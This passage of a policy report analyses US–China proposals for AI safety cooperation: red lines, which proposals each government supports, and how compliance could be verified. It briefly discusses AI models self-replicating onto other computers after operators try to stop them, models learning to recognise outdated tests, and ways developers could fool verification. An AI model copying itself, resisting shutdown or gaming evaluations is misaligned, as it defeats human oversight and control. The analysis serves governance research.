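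The international debate focuses on how AI systems behave, while national laws focus on how people use them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that bans on uses were more common and easier to enforce than bans on capabilities. About half of the use bans were in binding law, and about half named a way to detect violations. Legislators have long experience of banning conduct, but much less of banning capabilities in a product.

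American government documents favour red lines on how AI is used, mostly by the military. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, is also about use. The AI Action Plan calls for better evaluations of models' behaviour but does not prohibit any ability. Washington mostly leaves companies to set such thresholds. For example, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

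Chinese official texts refer more readily to the behaviour of AI systems, though in very general terms. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of these texts compiled by MIRI, an American research institute, includes a call to prevent "risks beyond human control" and to make sure people can press a "stop button". The precise thresholds are in the Shanghai framework, which is not binding on Chinese developers. China also supports red lines on how AI is used in weapons. In June its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that weapons should remain under human control.

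The two governments' documents therefore overlap most on military use. Two participants in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University proposed rules for it two weeks before Xi's September visit (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still allow a person with that authority to order such an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed either proposal.

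Governments find it harder to accept red lines on how AI is used when those lines bind their own security services. In 2021 China and other countries adopted a UNESCO recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but China still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused. Red lines on how AI systems behave avoid this difficulty because they restrict developers instead, but the companies object to them.

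### Vague lines and accusations

Critics expect vague red lines to do more to cause disputes than to improve safety. Almost any successful AI agent increases somebody's influence, so Beijing could call an American agent that buys computing power "power seeking", and Washington could say the same of a Chinese one. Because the Beijing statement links audits to market access, each country would gain commercially from such accusations. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and it would probably see a vague red line backed by trade penalties as such a pretext.

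A government can also agree to a red line and then define it so narrowly that it forbids nothing. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its paper described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would have given up almost nothing under the ban.

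The two governments already accuse each other without any agreed text, and a text would at least give them a common standard to argue over, provided its wording is clear. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Negotiators could also attach examples. For replication, they might state that a cloud service may add copies on its operator's own machines, but an agent may not install a model on a stranger's server. "Power seeking" would be very hard to clarify this way, so a first agreement should probably leave it out.

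### Precise lines and ageing numbers

However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. He was talking about AI that improves itself, but his point also applies to replication. A model's replication score on a fixed set of machines is easy to measure, but a developer could keep it under the limit while the model became dangerous in other ways. Another participant thought that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later, because systems might pass it without causing any harm.

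Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how far a company has automated its own research. Reporting would let governments adapt as they learn and give them the measurements that a red line needs, but it would not oblige anyone to stop. A former employee of a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and that trustworthiness is quite a strong argument for using them between rivals.

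Supporters can propose that the main text define the forbidden behaviour and an annex set the thresholds and tests, which specialists would revise every year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members speed up agreed cuts without ratifying a new treaty. In an agreement between two countries, either could block a revision. A blocked revision may not matter much for a capability threshold, because an old threshold covers more models as they improve, and developers on both sides will press for an update. An outdated test is more dangerous, since newer models may have learned to recognise it.

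### Have systems already crossed the line?

The Beijing statement called for tests to be ready before there was a serious risk of systems crossing its red lines. Nine months later, Pan and colleagues at Fudan reported that two open-weight models had already crossed the line on replication. At the time, OpenAI and Google were reporting the lowest level of risk for their own models. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues, whose laboratory is in the same city as Fudan, placed AI agents in a "yellow zone" for replication in the first edition of their risk report. These three different assessments were made within about eight months.

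The verdicts differ because the researchers used different tests and drew the line in different places. The Beijing statement forbids the ability to replicate. The Fudan result arguably violates that wording, even though the models were following instructions on the researchers' own machine. The same result would have been well within the rules if the line were against spreading to other people's computers.

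If the red line forbids the ability to self-replicate, it is too late to enforce it on open-weight models that can already do so, including the two from the Fudan experiment. Critics can fairly say that a line that both countries ignore from the first day would weaken every other line on the list. Moving the line is also risky. Companies have already relaxed their own rules on replication as their models improved, and if governments redraw a line whenever a system reaches it, the line will only describe current technology.

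The better reply is to redraw the red line once, before signing, so that it prohibits something neither government could tolerate, a system that keeps copying itself onto other people's computers after its operator has tried to stop it. In the published experiments, the researchers could still shut the copies down. The ability to replicate would become the yellow line. Today's models would already be past it, so their developers would have to adopt stricter safeguards from the day the agreement began. Companies in both countries would resist that, and a government that gave in would show that it had accepted the agreement in name only.

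## Which proposals have support in both capitals

Scientists from both countries have signed lists of red lines, but only the two governments can adopt them. Official support can range from agreeing to discuss a topic, to endorsing a principle, to accepting a duty to act. As of 5 December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to build something together on only one of the six proposals, incident notification. They shared a principle on nuclear weapons, and both had endorsed the voluntary UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure. On the rest, the public record consisted mostly of remarks by one side.

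Shortly before the September summit, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel polled 13 people for *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* on which topics were politically feasible. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on how likely official talks were to make progress and on how much the topic mattered.

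The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, nuclear risk again scored well, as did AI help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors.

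The samples are so small that if one of the seven former officials had raised a rating from 2 to 5, the group's average would have risen by 0.43 points. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and the former officials were all American, so the survey is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. The gap between the groups is still informative, because the former officials have watched talks with China fail and are probably better judges of what could survive a crisis than people who chose to join unofficial dialogues.

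In the table, "silence" means the government has made no known public statement on the point. The last two columns are partly inferred, because agencies that would lose from an agreement seldom announce their opposition.

| Proposal | US officials | Chinese officials | Experts | Main opponent in Washington | Main opponent in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear and other military decisions | affirmed in Lima for nuclear use; Bessent adds major military action | affirmed in Lima for nuclear use; silence on Bessent's addition | one of two topics Kimmel's former officials thought feasible | commanders who want faster decisions | armed forces wary of nuclear talks |
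| AI-enabled biological weapons | Trump's 2025 offer on verification; Bessent names it as a possible topic | official guidance describes the threat; silence on a joint programme | near the top of Kimmel's combined ratings | politicians who blame a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19 | officials wary of an American-run verification system |
| AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | UN norm; self-policing by companies; silence on a new limit for governments | UN norm; silence on a new limit | Brookings and Tsinghua participants have proposed rules | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | armed forces and Ministry of State Security |
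| Shared evaluation of loss of control | Bessent expects to exchange testing practices | silence on testing | contributors to the Singapore Consensus | officials and legislators who oppose sharing technology | security agencies |
| Incident notification | agreed | agreed | several detailed designs | officials who fear exposing weaknesses | officials who fear one-sided definitions |
| Joint red lines | Trump accepts "minimum guardrails"; silence on a list | general calls for human control; silence on a list | IDAIS and the Global Call | White House | developers of open-weight models |

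A government that says nothing about a proposal may not oppose it, since governments often keep quiet about what they are about to negotiate. Silence is more informative after the other side has raised the proposal publicly. Bessent announced on 10 November that he expected to exchange testing practices, and the Chinese readout nine days later did not take up the idea.

### What the policy documents have in common

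A project at Oxford University's Martin School made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' positions. It published a policy paper in January 2025, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), and a longer academic version in May, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The team gathered 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages, sorted them by the risk or policy each one discussed, and compared the two countries category by category.

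The study found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Policymakers and companies in both countries worry that AI systems are unreliable and that people cannot see how algorithms reach their results. Both also favour consulting many groups and using AI itself to improve safety. These are mostly ordinary regulatory concerns, and only reliability comes close to any of the six proposals. The method measures what people write about, which may differ from what their governments would sign.

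An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures and found that experts in both countries were concerned about AI escaping human control. It also quoted the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which both governments recognised risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

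Much of this evidence is now out of date. The Oxford policy paper is dated 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the government is still interested in testing models for biological and other security risks, but is much less concerned with matters such as bias. China has paid more attention to extreme risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes warnings about biological weapons, came out five months after the Oxford team had gathered its documents. A comparison made today would probably find less agreement on everyday harms and more on catastrophic misuse.

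### Unofficial talks and public opinion

Concordia AI counted 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The dialogues' recent results, including the IDAIS statements and the Brookings and Tsinghua proposals, mostly concern red lines, cyberattacks, biological misuse and nuclear command systems.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), written three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told his New York audience something similar in November. The similarity is encouraging, but people who take part in these dialogues are probably among the keenest supporters of cooperation in either country.

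Polls suggest that American politicians have some room to act. When Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Chinese opinion of AI is more favorable. In a 2024 Ipsos survey with about 1,000 respondents in each country, 83% of those in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population. Neither finding measures support for an agreement with the other country, and an American who wants safety rules at home may not want to negotiate them with Beijing.

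### The politics in Washington

Having Bessent in charge has helped, because he already runs the economic talks with He Lifeng and can take a proposal straight to Trump. But the Treasury controls very little of what the proposals would require. The Pentagon would have to change its own rules for military AI, and CAISI, the natural American partner for shared tests, belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. After Shenzhen he played down those differences and said all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions, AsiaOne reported.

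Trump's position changes with the audience. In a CBS interview released in early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", but that he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said that China had no such restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). But China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he said that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

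These remarks are consistent if Trump mainly objects to rules that other countries write or that slow only American companies. That would favour short arrangements between the two presidents, but a change of mind could undo them, since no joint text records what Trump says they agreed.

In the defence law of December 2024, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. But Congress could restrict technical cooperation by writing a clause for CAISI similar to the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special permission. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may not make such a clause less likely, because both parties are suspicious of China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee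 voted by a large majority for a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Kimmel gives a fair account of the sceptics' view that China gains from long talks that change nothing, and that both governments may care more about having a meeting to announce than about getting a result. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to judge the September summit partly by China's progress on its earlier promises. He was writing about the relationship in general, but the same test could apply to AI. The two governments could show that the incident channel works before they promise anything else.

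### The politics in Beijing

Chinese officials insist on equal terms. In September the two presidents agreed to base their relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that fairness includes not seeking a one-sided absolute advantage and that reciprocity means neither country ranks above the other, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *“习特二会”明确建设性战略稳定关系* (2026). These terms are hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to preserve the American lead. Beijing would almost certainly refuse an arrangement in which CAISI graded Chinese models but no Chinese laboratory could examine comparable American ones.

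Beijing also pairs risks with benefits, and the September texts give them equal weight. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state-media commentary, proposes talks on the limits of AI's use, keeping systems controllable, preventing malicious use and handling sudden dangers. It also calls for research exchanges and closer ties between the two countries' industries, and criticises technology and trade barriers. These points suggest what Chinese negotiators might want in return for safety work. In September, China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed calls to slow the development of frontier models, so Beijing is no more willing than Washington to slow down for the sake of safety.

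The two governments disagree most openly about which forum should lead AI governance. On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). During the summer, the UN had brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). After a July conference in Shanghai, Asia Times (2026) counted Chinese AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South.

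This dispute need not block a bilateral agreement. In 2024 each government backed the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The agreement could mention the UN's role without giving the UN authority over it, although Trump would have to accept that wording.

Chinese suspicion may be the larger obstacle. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the race. According to Kimmel, a Chinese state-media article accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

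### The link to chip controls

Beijing would most obviously ask for access to better chips, but American officials have refused to negotiate over this. Greer kept it out of the New York talks, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He also said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. If he is right, more H200s would not interest Beijing much, and Washington is determined to withhold the better chips that Beijing does want.

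George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that easy deals could build trust.

So far Beijing has not made relief from export controls a condition for talking. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. In 2022, by contrast, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after the speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. Beijing may regard Taiwan as more important than chips. It may also expect to bring up chips later, once Washington wants something specific. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where officials already discuss them.

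A related dispute concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Beijing objects to such accusations. They complicate shared evaluation in particular, because testing a hosted model also requires sending it many questions, and an American company may therefore be reluctant to give a Chinese laboratory wide access. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle, along with open-source models and chip controls.

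There is also the question of who should attend the talks. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Teams with such different expertise could easily agree on a broad phrase and get no further.

### Is "human control" an agreement?

Both governments often talk about human control, so supporters of the military proposal or of red lines could cite either one. But a broad phrase is easy to endorse, and there are several ways to check whether either government backs it with specific commitments.

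One way to test the two governments' support for a proposal is to see whether they endorse a longer text that includes it. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Neither the United States nor China signed it. They may have objected to another principle or to the forum, but a shared belief in human control was evidently not enough to get them to sign.

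Another question is which humans should control a model, since the interests of its user, its developer and the state can conflict. Kimmel notes that Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July, and warns that such words can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. The second meaning has a precedent. In 2014, Chinese regulators told banks to use "secure and controllable" technology. Foreign companies took this as pressure to buy Chinese products, and the regulators suspended the rules the next year.

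The phrase could be made into a specific rule, such as requiring an officer to check any AI-generated warning against an independent source before ordering an attack. Of the two governments, only Washington has come close to such a rule, with the Biden administration's 2022 promise on nuclear decisions. Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding nor Xinhua's Chinese readout includes such a rule.

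The phrase is therefore good evidence that both governments will discuss the subject, but not that either would accept a particular rule. Negotiators can still begin from words that both leaders have used, and an official who refuses to go further has to explain why.

### The six proposals ranked by political support

1. Incident notification comes first, since both governments have published nearly identical sentences agreeing to a channel. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. A voluntary channel has much more support than a duty to report.
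2. Human control of nuclear weapons is a close second. Leaders of both countries have affirmed it, Congress has endorsed the principle, and Kimmel's former officials thought nuclear risk one of the few feasible topics. Support falls off quickly once the proposal reaches early warning or conventional war.
3. Cooperation against biological weapons in the hands of terrorists has no joint text on AI behind it, but officials in both countries describe the threat in similar terms. Bessent has named the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic for the dialogue, Anadolu Agency reported. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 could still sink it.
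4. Shared evaluation has a clear sponsor in Bessent and none of equal rank in Beijing. It could overtake biology if a Chinese official publicly accepted his offer to exchange testing practices. The most modest version, exchanging definitions, would meet little resistance.
5. Limits on cyberattacks rank low even though Washington has pressed Beijing about AI-directed attacks, because neither government has offered to restrain its own hackers. The agencies that would have to give something up are powerful in both capitals. Helping each other against criminals would rank considerably higher.
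6. Joint red lines come last. Trump's remark about setting rules with Xi is the best sign in their favour, but he opposes strong regulation and Beijing has not confirmed the remark. This is also the least certain place in the ranking, because two presidents who wanted a short list could announce one at their next meeting.

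## Whether compliance can be checked without giving away secrets

A proposal that both governments like can still fail if neither can tell whether the other is complying. Vice President JD Vance raised this problem when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres. He answered that he did not know, partly because China might continue while the United States stopped.

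The two governments could let each other's inspectors in, but inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating will also learn other valuable information. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An agreement has to be open enough to reveal cheating, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting side may gain more by using what it has learned to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. Sometimes any agreement open enough to reveal cheating also reveals too much.

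Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies could check the numbers without any country opening its bases to inspectors.

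### The dilemma as a calculation

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might secretly arm. If we count future gains at full value, that state keeps its promise when

(s + d(1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The cheater also loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone learns of the new weapon at once.

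Suppose R is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success, the other side needs to detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20%, it needs to detect at least 87.5%. Suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than half of attempts would expose too many secrets. The two states can then limit a slower weapon, with the 10% chance, but not a faster one, with the 20% chance.

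AI resembles the faster weapon, because software changes quickly and an operator can copy a model's parameters onto a few drives. Inspectors could watch someone delete a model, as they once watched missiles being destroyed, but they would not learn whether other copies existed.

Civilian use makes the problem worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, single out two features of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply both the armed forces and the economy depend on it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used in both sectors, a close inspection exposes more. AI presents both problems. A model that finds flaws in hospital software so that engineers can repair them can also find them for an attacker. To find out how the model was used, an inspector might have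 to read the records of a company that also serves banks and the army.

The dilemma is probably worse for Beijing. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press and conceals more about its economy and armed forces, because inspectors there have more to discover. Private companies run most of the leading AI laboratories in both countries. This eases the dilemma somewhat, but less so as the armed forces adopt the same models.

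### Which joint work is safest

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of joint research in four areas. Such research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper concludes that researching verification and writing common protocols are safer than sharing infrastructure and conducting joint evaluations.

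Verification mostly confirms a claim that a developer has already made, so it need not uncover anything new about a model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluation methods are riskier to share because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance could also help a rival improve its own models. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Shared computers and software have many other uses, and either side could tamper with them.

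Each area has exceptions. Inspectors might learn about weaknesses in a data centre's hardware, and a country that helped design a checking tool could build in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Governments can also push for standards that favour their own companies. By contrast, general testing software such as Britain's Inspect reveals little, even though it counts as infrastructure.

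The study's safer category of protocols includes a common definition of an AI incident, which the proposed incident channel needs. Bessent's proposed exchange of best practices would mostly fit in that category too, but a joint test of an unreleased model would not.

The study assessed only risks, and nearly all its authors work at Western institutions, so Beijing might rank the areas differently. Beijing also already distrusts American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied building. But some Chinese researchers are interested in verification. On 24 November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They acknowledge that some methods are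 more mature than others, and that the methods need more testing and discussion with governments and companies.

### Methods and how ready they are

Checking compliance means confirming that a country's declarations are true and that it is not hiding anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

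The simplest starting point is a declaration, in which each government lists its large data centres or the tests its developers have run. Governments could exchange such lists now. A list proves little by itself, but inspectors can compare it with other evidence, and they can expose a false entry more easily than activity a government never declared.

People are the next easiest source of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from MIRI, estimates that countries could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes in less than a year. Inspectors would question engineers in neutral places, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. Neither method needs access to a model. Baker and colleagues warn that it is unclear how well they would work, because engineers might lie convincingly and a small, loyal team could cheat without anyone reporting it.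 A Chinese engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors would also risk prosecution for revealing state secrets, even if the agreement promised protection.

Monitoring data centres would provide stronger evidence. In one scheme, devices called network taps record the data that chips send each other. A separate computer that both sides trust then repeats a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If an operator had falsified 5% of its records, checking 60 of them this way would expose the fraud about 95% of the time. The inspectors could be told only whether the results matched, so the model would stay secret.

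Electric current can also reveal what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from an AI chip and built a detector using only recordings of permitted work (idling and answering users). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments in which the chip was training a model, even when the operator disguised the training in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, typically within three seconds.

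The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors who monitored 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the signals. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are initially recording permitted work, the detector may miss later training without giving any sign of failure.

Some chips can produce evidence themselves. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area and signs a statement identifying the program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this is better suited to small checks on a single chip than to a whole frontier training run. Each country would also have to trust chips that the other might have designed or tampered with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a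 draft treaty from MIRI, concedes that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state.

All these devices have to be installed in the right data centres. To find hidden ones, governments would track chips from the factory onwards and look for any that had been smuggled. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers specialised AI chips but leaves out consumer graphics cards. It also assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether governments would accept them.

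*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Its plan includes a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where computers could check secret material without showing it to anyone. Companies have begun to build the parts. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the company Amodo, describes Amodo's own trial of network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips and a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing. At that site, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, but these trials are a better sign of progress than another design on paper.

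### Proving that a test was honest

In the shared replication test described earlier, CAISI could not tell which secret model the Shanghai laboratory had really tested. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem. It is a mathematical way to show someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which applies the idea to language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model parameters without disclosing them. Each answer comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. If Shanghai published its commitment before CAISI sent the questions, it could not secretly switch to a weaker model partway through the test.

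Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve took about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Checking one proof took about 17 seconds. These demands are far too high for a chatbot with millions of users, but may be acceptable for a few hundred test runs. FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the software exactly matches the protocol they proved secure.

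Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs would not show that Shanghai had committed its strongest model, or that the model had performed as well as it could. A laboratory that wanted to hide an ability could still submit last year's model and prove that this model produced every answer.

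### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. Satellites show new buildings and power lines, and spies may learn what happens inside. Much Cold War arms control relied on this kind of monitoring because it did not require either side to admit inspectors. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a model to translate novels or to attack power grids.

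Publicly proving a violation can also reveal how it was detected. If Washington published an intercepted message to prove that Beijing had cheated, Beijing would learn which channel to close, but if Washington kept the message secret, other countries would have to take the accusation on trust. Publishing detection methods carries a similar risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on catching violators can also serve as a guide for them.

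### Sorting the six proposals

Most of this technical work deals with limits on large-scale AI development, but the six proposals contain few such limits. Some parts of the proposals need no inspectors, because each government would want to do its part anyway. Violating some of the other parts would leave evidence, while violating others would leave almost none.

| Proposal | Works without checking | Evidence available, often after a breach | No reliable check at present |
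|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of military decisions | a person gives any nuclear launch order | an accident that investigators or reporters expose | how far officers relied on AI advice |
| AI-enabled biological weapons | each country screens its own DNA orders | test orders that suppliers fail to block | a secret state programme |
| AI cyberattacks on infrastructure | action against criminals who threaten both countries | a blackout or other disruption | dormant access that the victim has not found |
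| Shared evaluation | exchange of definitions and methods | results on public models | whether a laboratory tested its strongest secret model |
| Incident notification | warnings that also protect the sender | an unreported accident that the other country traces | an accident that leaves no trace abroad |
| Joint red lines | keeping one's own systems under control | release of an open-weight model that fails a test | models that a company uses only internally |

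Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends what it calls a modest and pragmatic approach, "AI safety in parallel". The name fits arrangements in which each country improves its own safety and shares some of what it learns. Each country has its own reason to comply, since if China stopped screening DNA orders, for example, its own population would be in more danger too. Such arrangements can still break down if a government neglects them or wants the safety without paying for it.

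The evidence in the middle column varies in quality. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so a forbidden release would be easy to prove. A blackout is obvious, but the victim still has to establish who caused it. A country that failed to report an accident can claim it did not know about it.

Compliance is hardest to check for military software and secret work. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of effort, because the software is easy to move and armies will not let rivals study it. The technical methods would help most with red lines on companies' internal models, which run in large data centres. Even there, it would be easier to show that a company was training a model than to show what the model could do. A small model that can copy itself may also need so few chips that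 monitoring large data centres would miss it.

### Is a promise that nobody can check worth making?

Sceptics answer that a government keeps such a promise only while it has no reason to break it, so the promise changes nothing. Their best example is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. They can add that an unchecked promise may bind the United States more than China. CNN exposed the American military's error over the Chinese cargo ship, but a Chinese newspaper would have struggled to publish a similar story about China's armed forces.

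Coe and Vaynman's inequality suggests when the sceptics are right. Using the earlier figures, with a 10% chance of success, and assuming the other side never detects an unfinished programme, the promise holds as long as the gain from cheating is no more than 20. Handing a nuclear launch decision to a computer offers most governments little or no gain. Dormant access to an enemy's power grid could be very valuable in a war, so a promise to give it up is much less likely to last without a way to check.

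The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, had no inspectors. Britain and Germany had both joined and held large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield. Each expected retaliation, so the ban alone cannot explain their restraint. Italy had also joined, but in the 1930s it used gas against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind.

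Unverified promises can be useful even if they would not stop a determined government. Officials can cite them in arguments inside their own government, as with the nuclear pledges, and potential whistleblowers can use them to tell what counts as a violation. If both armed forces have promised to keep people in charge, a commander who sees a strange movement by the other side also has slightly less reason to fear that a machine has started an attack. But relying on the other side's promise is dangerous if it is false.

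If a promise can't be verified, negotiators can sometimes replace it with a narrower, verifiable one. For human control of military decisions, each side could invite the other to watch an exercise, using harmless data, in which officers have to find the mistake in a false warning from an AI system. The visitors would see whether a procedure for catching such mistakes exists and whether anyone has practised it, though not how the officers would behave in a real crisis.

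## Whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones: the arguments

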